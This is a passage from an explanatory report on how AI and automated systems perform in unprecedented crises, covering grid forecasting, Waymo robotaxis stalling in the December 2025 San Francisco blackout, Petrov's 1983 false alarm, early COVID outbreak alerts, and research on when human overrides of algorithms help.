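Other studies found adaptation harder. In *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021), updating a model with new observations made almost no difference, and the error of one common type of model stayed at 8.20%. A few weeks of new data may have too little influence on a model fitted to years of old data unless it is designed to change quickly. The study suggests adding data on people's movements, which show a lockdown directly. Longer-range forecasts have the added difficulty that demand may return to normal during the period they cover. *Efficient mid-term forecasting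 of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) reports that the shift in demand remained hard to model even when the lockdown dates were supplied afterwards.

### AI in control rooms today

Grid operators in the United States and elsewhere already use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict supply and demand, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that it is also used to decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and results that nobody can audit have held back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Investigators would need that record after a blackout.

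Newer tools are meant to advise operators during an emergency. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes software that would give operators recommendations in real time. Choi has presented a tool from an American national laboratory that uses a locally run AI model to interpret control-room alarms. It could help when hundreds of alarms arrive at once, but at FirstEnergy it would have had nothing to interpret after 14:14 unless it also had access to the raw measurements.

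RAND warns that AI might act erratically in a natural disaster or another emergency that its training data represent poorly. It also ran thousands of simulations in which only some grid operators had AI. As more operators gained AI, the whole grid's performance began to decline, because operators without AI struggled to respond to unexpected moves by those with it. This is a coordination problem that would apply even in familiar conditions.

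AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a plan by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services to test AI tools on a range of scenarios in a replica control room. The tools combine language models with explicit knowledge of physics, partly to reduce the models' errors. The announcement reports no results yet. These tests would come closer to showing how AI handles new events, but varied scenarios would not by themselves show how a tool handles a fault unlike those it learned from.

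The cyclone experiment with FourCastNet suggests a stricter test. Researchers could train one copy of a grid model on simulated faults of every kind and another on the same set without overvoltage cascades, then test both copies on the conditions in Spain at 12:32. Grids suit this method because engineers know the physics and can simulate as many faults as they like.

However, a simulator includes only the mechanisms that its designers thought of. When Albustami and Taha removed the overvoltage relays from three of their simulated grids, the cascades disappeared. A model trained on a simulator without those relays could learn from thousands of examples that voltage rises are harmless.

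## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, stopped at dark traffic lights, blocking streets. The cars could cross junctions without working lights, but many were waiting for a person to confirm that they should.

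### From noon to the suspension of service

Most of the figures come from a filing that Waymo (2026) made to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state agencies that regulate driverless taxis. The company detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon. The utility, PG&E, says the significant outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power, according to Smart Cities Dive.

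At about 3 p.m. Waymo began to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power, but it kept carrying passengers. Waymo reports no notable trouble at unlit traffic lights during the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for remote help rose well above the usual volume. Responses took longer, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

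Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the CPUC's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest ended with someone retrieving it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic human drivers. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but the 1,593 figure is a count of stops, and only 829 cars were in the area.

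The 96% figure offers limited reassurance because it reflects how the stops ended but not how long they lasted. A car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes and then drove on counts the same as one that waited for two minutes. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, city supervisors asked Waymo how long its cars had obstructed traffic, and the company declined to say.

### Why the cars stopped

Drivers are supposed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns, and Waymo's cars follow the same rule. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the day, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings.

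Sometimes, however, a car sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and stayed put until it got an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. The software may well have learned to recognise dark signals from examples, but people chose the policy of requesting confirmation and waiting. The failure is therefore poor evidence that training a model on past events leaves it unable to recognise new ones.

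On an ordinary day, a failed signal prompts only a few cars to request checks, and staff answer promptly. Waymo writes that the approach also worked in smaller outages. At the March hearing, the company said that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. That fleet had more than 2,500 cars around the time of the blackout, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports. This staffing is enough only if cars usually need help at different times, but in a blackout hundreds request the same check at once.

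Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how fast its staff answered, so these numbers are hypothetical. If 20 requests arrive each minute and staff can answer 15, the queue grows by five a minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge in requests and the suspension, 275 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will wait 275 / 15, or about 18 minutes. If a quarter fewer requests arrived, or 15 a minute, staff could keep up and no queue would form.

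Suspending the service would not clear the backlog immediately, because cars would still have to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or a parking space. If requests fell to five a minute, staff would need about another 27 minutes to catch up.

A real queue would not grow so steadily. A waiting car makes no new requests, which slows the growth, but it may also block other cars that then need help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that evening. In such a jam, staff may have to free one car before another can move, so answering requests in the order they arrive works badly. Smith suspected that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests were inadequate, which could make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

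The cars also apparently had no shared information that the whole area had lost power, which would have made most of the questions unnecessary. The fleet could have worked this out by combining reports from several cars, though a single car could not easily do so. Suppose a given signal is dark 0.1% of the time from its own fault and 0.01% of the time from an area-wide power cut. After one dark signal, the chance of a power cut is only about 9%. If a second car finds the next signal dark too, the chance rises to 99%, because two separate faults at the same moment are much less likely than one power cut. Waymo's cars were encountering dark signals hours before the surge in requests.

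### Did the cars lose their connection?

A competing explanation is that the blackout cut the cars off from the people who were supposed to help them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and CBS News attributes the stalled cars to the loss of their 5G connection.

Loss of signal probably accounts for only some of the stops. Waymo told the hearing that its system was overwhelmed, and a surge of requests could have overwhelmed the staff only if the requests were reaching them. Nobody outside the company can say how many cars were waiting in the queue and how many had no signal. The difference matters for the next emergency because more staff would not help a car that can't contact them.

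### The city's account

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments, reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive about a car in the way of a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

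The fire department's records identify three cases in which Waymo cars interfered with its work:

- At about 2:20 p.m., the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it.
- Dispatchers sent out an ambulance at 5:14 p.m. A stalled car stopped it on the way, and it arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The city sent driverless-car companies two messages to avoid the area, but a Waymo car blocked the avenue and one of the fire department's units. At 5:53 p.m. a dispatcher was still on hold.

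The city found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved stalled Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one of those held up a vehicle for 41 minutes. City staff believe these numbers are too low because people were too busy to write everything down. They acknowledge that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Emergency calls were about 40% above the daily average, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars.

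| Point in dispute | Waymo | City departments |
|---|---|---|
| When problems began | About 5 p.m. | First blocked fire crew at about 2:20 p.m. |
| Stalled cars that first responders moved | Two that it knew of | At least four incidents |
| Effect of suspending service at 5:55 p.m. | Cars began to park or return to depots | Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m. |

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a news report on the hearing, says that according to city officials, people had moved more than 60 cars by hand. This is consistent with Waymo's count of two, because the larger number also includes cars that the company's own staff retrieved. CBS News describes 63 cars stopped in intersections, but Waymo's figure for retrievals includes cars parked out of the way of traffic. The two counts that do conflict are two and at least four,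 and both sides may have missed some cars.

The disagreement about timing is more important. The city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told the hearing that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. A few stranded cars among hundreds might not have shown up in Waymo's request volume, so both accounts could be honest. But dispatchers had been calling the hotline for about an hour when Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle at 4 p.m. that it was still serving the city and monitoring the situation. Like the calls to FirstEnergy's control room in 2003, their calls were a warning independent of the company's own data.

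The hotline had also failed during an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo's Sam Cooper admitted at the March hearing that the company "did not perform well" in communicating during the blackout.

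### A failure of management or of software?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune in the first days after the blackout that the taxis' problems were an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said it did not look like a software failure in the cars. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

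The figures Waymo later released mostly support this. The cars crossed thousands of dark signals, and those that stopped usually drove on eventually. If Waymo had suspended the service at 3 p.m., when it was already calling some cars back, far fewer would have been on the street at 5 p.m.

But the software also determined what a car did while it waited, and some cars waited in a traffic lane. If every car had pulled over after a minute without an answer, the same staff shortage would have done much less harm. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 system is supposed to bring itself to a safe state without help, while a level 3 system relies on a person to take over when needed. Smith writes that a system that pauses in a lane where a human driver wouldn't should arguably count as level 3.

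Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, instead blamed the requirement for human involvement. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that regulators had set the city up for failure by requiring one. Koopman and Riggs agree that the cars could have driven better that evening, but they differ on whether Waymo needed better human support for its cars or less dependence on it.

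### What Waymo changed

Waymo's filing describes two technical remedies, one of which is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the hypothetical queue, only 25 cars would have been waiting if the alert had gone off after five minutes, and the delay would have been less than two minutes. The company could then have paused the service or called in more staff.

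The other is a system for marking a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, told the March hearing that Waymo can now inform the fleet of a region-wide outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". If this halved the requests in the example to ten a minute, staff could keep up with them and also clear a backlog of 275 in 55 minutes.

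However, a blackout that takes down the mobile network could stop the mark from reaching the cars. Skipping the confirmation also removes a check. On 20 December, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop would be wrong. A regional mark does not show which junctions have an officer, so each car has to detect the officer itself.

Waymo also told the supervisors that it had trained its hotline staff further and created a way to prioritize urgent problems. It would not give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would have enough capacity to answer faster.

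### What regulators have required

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the other state regulator, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several relevant to the blackout. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet or where it operates. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

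Some of these rules implement an earlier state law, so the blackout did not prompt all of them. The 30-second rule addresses the hotline directly. The two-minute rule would help less if cars were again stuck in a queue for permission to move, because they may not be able to leave on command.

The rules also require less than San Francisco wanted. The city had asked regulators to require emergency plans scaled to the size of each fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Koopman wanted companies to prove that their cars would cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure.

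The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has so far moved more slowly on emergencies. In August 2026 its staff approved Waymo's updated safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The city had argued that companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), which a commissioner proposed in September, would change the rules on permits, exemptions and airport service, but it has no section on stalled cars or emergency plans.

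### Crowds and floods

San Francisco does not appear to have had a blackout of similar size since, so Waymo's changes have not been tested in the situation they were made for. Dozens of its cars did get stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show on 4 July 2026, three days after the emergency rules took effect. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

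KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that Lurie then wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". California mayors have little power over driverless cars in their own cities. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches.

On 18 November, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams during a storm because they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused its service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, it paused rides across the Bay Area before more storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Waymo had therefore become quicker to take its cars off the road, at least when it had enough warning from a forecast.

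### Context awareness, or one more fact

A car that receives the blackout mark is context-aware in a narrow sense, because a fact it cannot see from the junction changes how it interprets a dark traffic signal. But people at Waymo decided after the blackout to send the cars the state of the power supply, much as the designers of a tour guide like Dey's have to choose its inputs. The mark does not help with a flooded street or a crowd leaving a fireworks show, and the car would need separate information about each.

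It is still a useful addition, because power cuts recur and a car can benefit from knowing about one without understanding the electricity grid. For emergencies that nobody has listed, Waymo could use a rule that applies whatever the cause, like a stock exchange's circuit breaker. For example, if the average wait for remote help passed two minutes, the company could stop accepting rides and tell every waiting car to pull over. The alert in Waymo's filing is similar, but it responds only to requests about traffic signals that aren't working.

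Such a rule would have limited the damage on 20 December and perhaps on 4 July. In other emergencies, pulling over could be the wrong response. After an earthquake, hundreds of parked cars might line the streets that fire engines and evacuees need. In a flood, a car at the kerb might be in rising water. Someone would still have to find out what had happened and send the cars somewhere better, possibly without a working phone network.

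## What human judgement adds, and how often it helps

A person who moves parked robotaxis away from rising water uses knowledge that the cars' software lacks. Contextual judgement means using knowledge missing from a system's inputs to accept, reinterpret or override its output. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula, which has no term for broken legs because hardly anyone in its data had one.

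Meehl's example, now called a broken-leg cue, is unusually clear. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, a broken leg nearly always keeps a person at home, and predicting this requires no doubtful theory. Few clues in a crisis are as easy to check or interpret. A rumour that a president has fled is hard to check and, even if true, may not show whether the army will keep fighting.

Meehl also warned that people see broken legs too often. Suppose the formula is right 90% of the time when it predicts a trip to the cinema. Overriding it because of a real broken leg corrects a wrong prediction, but doing so because the professor sounded tired cuts the chance of being right from 90% to 10%, an average loss of 0.8 correct predictions. Overrides therefore improve accuracy only if there are fewer than 1.25 mistaken ones for each justified one. If missing a broken leg did a hundred times as much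 harm as any other error, up to 125 mistaken overrides would be acceptable for each justified one.

### What a person can supply

A person can contribute a fact the system lacks, an explanation of what has changed, or knowledge of what the system is for. The map researchers had a radar image that Google's traffic software lacked. The French electricity forecasters who thought a lockdown weekday would resemble a Saturday had an explanation of why demand had changed. In the 2010 flash crash, the fund group was trying to protect its investors, so someone watching its program sell faster as buyers disappeared could have seen that it was defeating that purpose.

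People can also ask others for information, as MISO's staff did when they phoned a neighbouring grid coordinator about a line. They may also have the authority to stop a system, which they can use without any special insight. People who see a problem but lack that authority may achieve little. San Francisco's dispatchers knew that Waymo's cars were in the way, but only Waymo could suspend the service.

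### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A computer algorithm reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes it reported four more launches and changed its warning from a launch to a missile attack. It rated the alert's reliability as "highest", according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*.

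Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the higher command centre that the alarm was false. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, lists other reasons Petrov later gave: a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in a tense year, a real one would involve far more missiles, and the satellite system was new and known to raise false alarms.

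The BBC reports that radar operators told Petrov they had registered no missiles. If they were using ground-based radar, this was weak evidence at first. Such radars gave up to 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from satellites (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*), so even in a real attack they would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes.

Petrov's argument about the five missiles could also have been wrong, because a limited attack was possible and even a massive one might begin with a few detected launches. He later told the BBC that he thought the odds had been 50-50.

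Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite, the American missile fields in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. High clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The Soviet designers had chosen a low viewing angle to keep natural light out, but near the equinox that angle let it in. Petrov knew none of this and could not explain the alarm, but he judged that it was probably false.

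The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite the next year that watched the same missile fields from a different angle. A reflection could then affect only one satellite at a time, so the system could do part of Petrov's check itself.

### How much was luck?

Podvig thinks the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The alarm had apparently gone up the whole chain of command automatically, and officers at several more levels could have recognised it as false. Soviet leaders also planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. Until then, they could at most have issued a preliminary command that made it possible to transmit a launch order. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig says in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). The BBC writes that retaliation would have been almost certain, but Podvig's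 view is better supported because it rests on how the command system worked.

Petrov thought that his colleagues would have raised the alarm, because he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. But an incident in the mid-1970s suggests that doubting an alert was more common than he assumed. Because of a technical fault, about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces received an order to go on alert. According to Podvig, only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the mistake.

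That is a good record, but it shows the danger of a system in which any one person can do the damage. If each centre had a one-in-thirty chance of obeying a mistaken order, the chance that at least one of thirty would obey would be about 64%.

An officer who dismissed every warning of a nuclear attack would have been right throughout the Cold War, because no attack came. Petrov's success therefore can't show whether he would have recognised a real attack. The system's poor reputation, which helped him reject a false alarm, could also have led him to reject a genuine warning.

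Context doesn't always reach the people who need it, either. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and the early-warning system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the operators.

### HealthMap, ProMED and the outbreak in Wuhan

Petrov had to judge whether a signal was real. When the first reports of COVID-19 appeared, the harder question was how serious they were.

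Boston Children's Hospital runs HealthMap, which searches news, social media and other online sources for signs of disease. It uses machine learning and feedback from human analysts, according to the Hoover Institution's *National Security Task Force May 2021 Report* (2021). ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, is a mailing list on which experts collect reports of outbreaks and comment on them.

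At 11:12 p.m. in Boston on 30 December 2019, HealthMap sent the first public alert outside China about unidentified pneumonia in Wuhan. The alert rated the seriousness at 3 out of 5, and HealthMap's researchers took days to recognise its importance, according to AP's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?*. Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist in New York and a deputy editor of ProMED, had started work on her own alert four hours earlier, after a contact emailed her a link to a Chinese forum. According to AP, ProMED's report came out about half an hour after HealthMap's.

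HealthMap's bulletin was one line long and said that seven people were in critical condition, according to a 2020 article on the Pulitzer Center's website. ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) included two translated news reports and a long comment from a moderator who had covered SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases. The moderator wrote that the online rumours were very reminiscent of those at the start of SARS.

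The moderator then considered plague, which had occurred in Inner Mongolia in November, but the latest report called the Wuhan cases viral, so doctors had presumably ruled out bacteria. The moderator asked whether they had ruled out legionnaires' disease and tested for known viruses, and asked readers for information about the patients, their contacts and their symptoms. On 2 January, ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2020) called it plausible that a new virus had jumped from wildlife to people at a Wuhan market, but labelled this as speculation.

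HealthMap's alert contained no comparison with SARS, no competing explanations and no questions. But ProMED gave no score, so the two assessments can't be compared directly. HealthMap's rating of 3 was also defensible for an outbreak with 27 known cases and no reported deaths.

The moderator made at least one mistake, praising the local government for being more transparent than the authorities had been about SARS. That same day, the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates about the virus, and local authorities summoned him for questioning several hours later.

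Sources disagree about whether ProMED or HealthMap issued the first alert. *Monitoring online media reports for the early detection of unknown* compared three systems and found that ProMED was the timeliest, while AP and the Pulitzer Center put HealthMap's alert first. The order makes little difference, because both systems depended on people in China who had already written about the outbreak. The two systems were also not fully independent, since HealthMap helps run ProMED's website.

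Pollack described the reports as "déjà vu for SARS", so her judgement also came from a past event. COVID-19 was new but closely resembled an outbreak she knew, and someone who had never heard of SARS might have rated the reports no more serious than HealthMap did. Making the right comparison quickly took skill, but measuring that skill would require a count of the other outbreaks that reminded ProMED's editors of SARS and turned out not to be serious.

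### Experts against formulas

Famous successes like those of Petrov and the map researchers are a poor guide to how often people improve on a machine. Psychologists have collected better evidence by comparing experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In 2000 Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies from many fields. No more than 5% favoured the experts, according to Meehl's preface to a 1996 edition of his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In nearly half of the studies, the experts and the formulas did about equally well.

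Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. In the most rigorous group of studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners.

Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews. An interview would make a broken leg obvious, but it also supplies vivid details that have little to do with the outcome.

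The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to this way of predicting. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport is right if someone knows something else about that delinquent that affects the chance. Otherwise 80% is the best available estimate.

The reviews are strong evidence against replacing formulas with experts in routine work, but much weaker evidence against letting experts override formulas in rare cases. An expert who caught every unusual event that made the formula wrong could still do worse than the formula overall because of small errors on ordinary days.

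### When staff change a company's forecasts

Sales forecasting gives more direct evidence about overrides, because staff start with a computer's forecast and change it when they think they can improve it. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain. On average, staff changed 75% of them.

At the three companies that were not retailers, staff changes to forecasts reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. The error would have fallen by more than 20 points if staff had made only the downward changes. More than a third of their upward changes were in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute mainly to optimism.

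Large changes to forecasts tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) report the same pattern in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so people usually make one only for a good reason. Forecasters seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job.

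People also find explanations too easily. On the day in December 2003 when American forces were reported to have captured Saddam Hussein, the price of US government bonds rose, then fell half an hour later. Fildes and Goodwin recount that Bloomberg News used the capture to explain both movements. An explanation that fits either outcome does not justify overriding a forecast.

The retailer's upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. Its staff aimed high on purpose, because they were estimating how much stock would prevent shortages rather than the most likely sales. A standard measure of accuracy therefore made them look incompetent. But they still called the results "forecasts", so other managers could easily misunderstand the numbers.

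Newer evidence is less favourable to the forecasters. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Staff changes to the algorithm's forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. They found little evidence that staff made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Staff seemed to respond to irrelevant or weak cues instead.

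### Testing whether experts know something extra

An expert can be less accurate than a model and still know something useful. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with an outcome that depends on two things:

outcome = X + U + random noise

The model receives only X, while the expert sees both X and U but notes only whether each is positive or negative. The model may then make better predictions, even without U. Choosing between them on accuracy alone would mean replacing the expert and losing the information in U.

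Alur and colleagues' test pairs cases that have the same, or nearly the same, inputs to the model. If the expert knows nothing beyond those inputs, swapping the expert's two predictions within a pair should not change accuracy on average. The test repeatedly swaps predictions within randomly chosen pairs and measures how often the swapped predictions are at least as accurate as the real ones. If this rarely happens, the expert probably has useful information beyond those inputs.

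Suppose the two patients in each of ten pairs have the same risk score. In each pair, only one patient needed hospital care, and the doctor admitted only one. A doctor with no information beyond the score would choose correctly in about five pairs, and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing correctly in all ten. Ten correct choices would therefore be strong evidence that the doctor had extra information.

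Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but their decisions still contained information that the score did not capture. This does not show that doctors should overrule the score whenever they disagree with it. A hospital might do better to find out what the doctors notice and add it to the score.

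The test also needs many similar cases, so it can't show whether anyone has useful knowledge about an unprecedented event. At best, it could identify people who have regularly contributed something extra in ordinary cases.

### Overrides by judges, volunteers and subway managers

Judges often see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes a study in which judges followed recommendations from one such score, the PSA, 70% of the time. In a 2025 study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than an algorithm recommended. When researchers gave a machine learning model additional information, it predicted these judges' decisions more accurately but the less successful judges' decisions less accurately. The successful judges may have been better at picking out what mattered, though the sample was small.

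Bias may also explain some of judges' departures from recommendations. *Man and machine* reports longer sentences for Black convicts in one study.

People may even reject advice because of how accepting it would look. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI system was 85% accurate. Those given reason to care about their image followed its advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. Each additional rejection therefore reduced correct answers by about 0.6 (2.7 / 4.5), so the answers people gave instead were right only about 25% of the time.

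All this evidence comes from ordinary cases. *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions* (2026) reports an experiment closer to a shock, a simulated subway flood. Over a series of episodes, people predicted conditions and decided whether to let trains pass. The researchers compared them with a computer agent that learns from stored experiences.

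In episodes 4 to 6, people's predictions became more accurate than the agent's. When the number of trapped trains jumped in episode 7, people overcorrected, and their errors rose while the agent's kept falling. People recovered in the final episodes. They may therefore be least reliable just after a frightening event, when others most want them to take over. But nobody is in danger in a simulation, and real subway managers have far more experience than the participants.

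### Two people and a machine

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which a person and an AI system first decide independently, as an alternative to having the person approve or reject the AI's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person chooses between the two.

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right in three situations:

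- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- Only the first person is right, and the second person agrees: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098.
- Only the AI is right, and the second person agrees with it: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

These add up to 82.6%, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, the method's accuracy is 86.8%, and the people make the result worse.

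Berger and colleagues tested the method on six existing sets of human and machine decisions, which covered skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasting. One set contained 422 questions from ForecastBench, with forecasts by a language model. The method was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28–44% fewer human decisions. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six sets.

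Keeping people involved may still be worthwhile because at least one person approves every decision, which matters if someone has to take responsibility. The method might also help in unfamiliar cases where the machine is much less accurate than usual, but these data do not test that.

Consulting a second person only when the first person and the machine disagree offers no protection against mistakes they share. Such mistakes could easily happen in an unprecedented event. For example, a chatbot and an official might both dismiss a report of an overnight capture because it sounds absurd.

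### When supervision fails

Supervision can fail simply because there is too little time, as in the last seconds before the Iberian blackout. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research which found that people rely on algorithms when the algorithms perform better on average and people have to decide quickly. In an emergency, they could therefore rely on a system just when the conditions that produced its good average no longer hold.

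One person may also have too many cases to supervise. Waymo's remote staff fell behind when hundreds of cars needed help at once, but overload can be routine too. At the retailer in Fildes and Goodwin's study, four people were responsible for more than 26,000 forecasts a week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves about 22 seconds per forecast, and they changed only about 8% of them. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings tend to change more of the early forecasts and fewer of the later ones as they tire.

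People can also become less attentive during long quiet periods. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for rare double jumps, and they missed more after the first half-hour. Over years, people can also lose the skills they would need to take over. Because systemic financial crises are rare, many regulators will never have handled one.

People may also trust the machine too much, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003 when they dismissed phone calls because their alarms were silent. Rules can encourage this. Petrov's protocol required him to base his decision on the computer's readouts, and he said nobody would have criticised him for passing the warning on. He did not pass it on, and was reprimanded for mistakes in his logbook. According to Forden and colleagues, Petrov believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for a system the authorities had rushed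 into service. People who expect to be blamed for overriding the machine, but not for following it, have a strong incentive to follow it.

### When a person in charge is likely to help

The cases and studies suggest five conditions, though no study has tested them together in a real crisis.

| Condition | A case where it held | A case where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The person has relevant information that the system lacks | MISO's staff learned by phone that a line was out | Sales staff often responded to weak cues |
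| There is time to use it | Petrov had several minutes | Spain's grid operators had seconds |
| There are few enough cases to examine | Petrov's crew had one alarm to assess | Waymo's staff had hundreds of waiting cars |
| The person can act on the conclusion | Waymo's managers could suspend the service | San Francisco's dispatchers could only call the company |
| A mistaken override does limited harm | A brief trading halt | Dismissing a real missile attack |

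Relevant information matters most, because time and authority are of little use to someone who has no information the machine lacks. Organisations can check for this in practice by asking for the specific fact behind an override before it takes effect. "The professor has broken his leg" is a good reason to override, while "this doesn't look right" is only a reason to investigate further. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording the reason for every change to a forecast so that staff can learn which reasons are good. In their survey, 69% of companies said they did this, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did it effectively.

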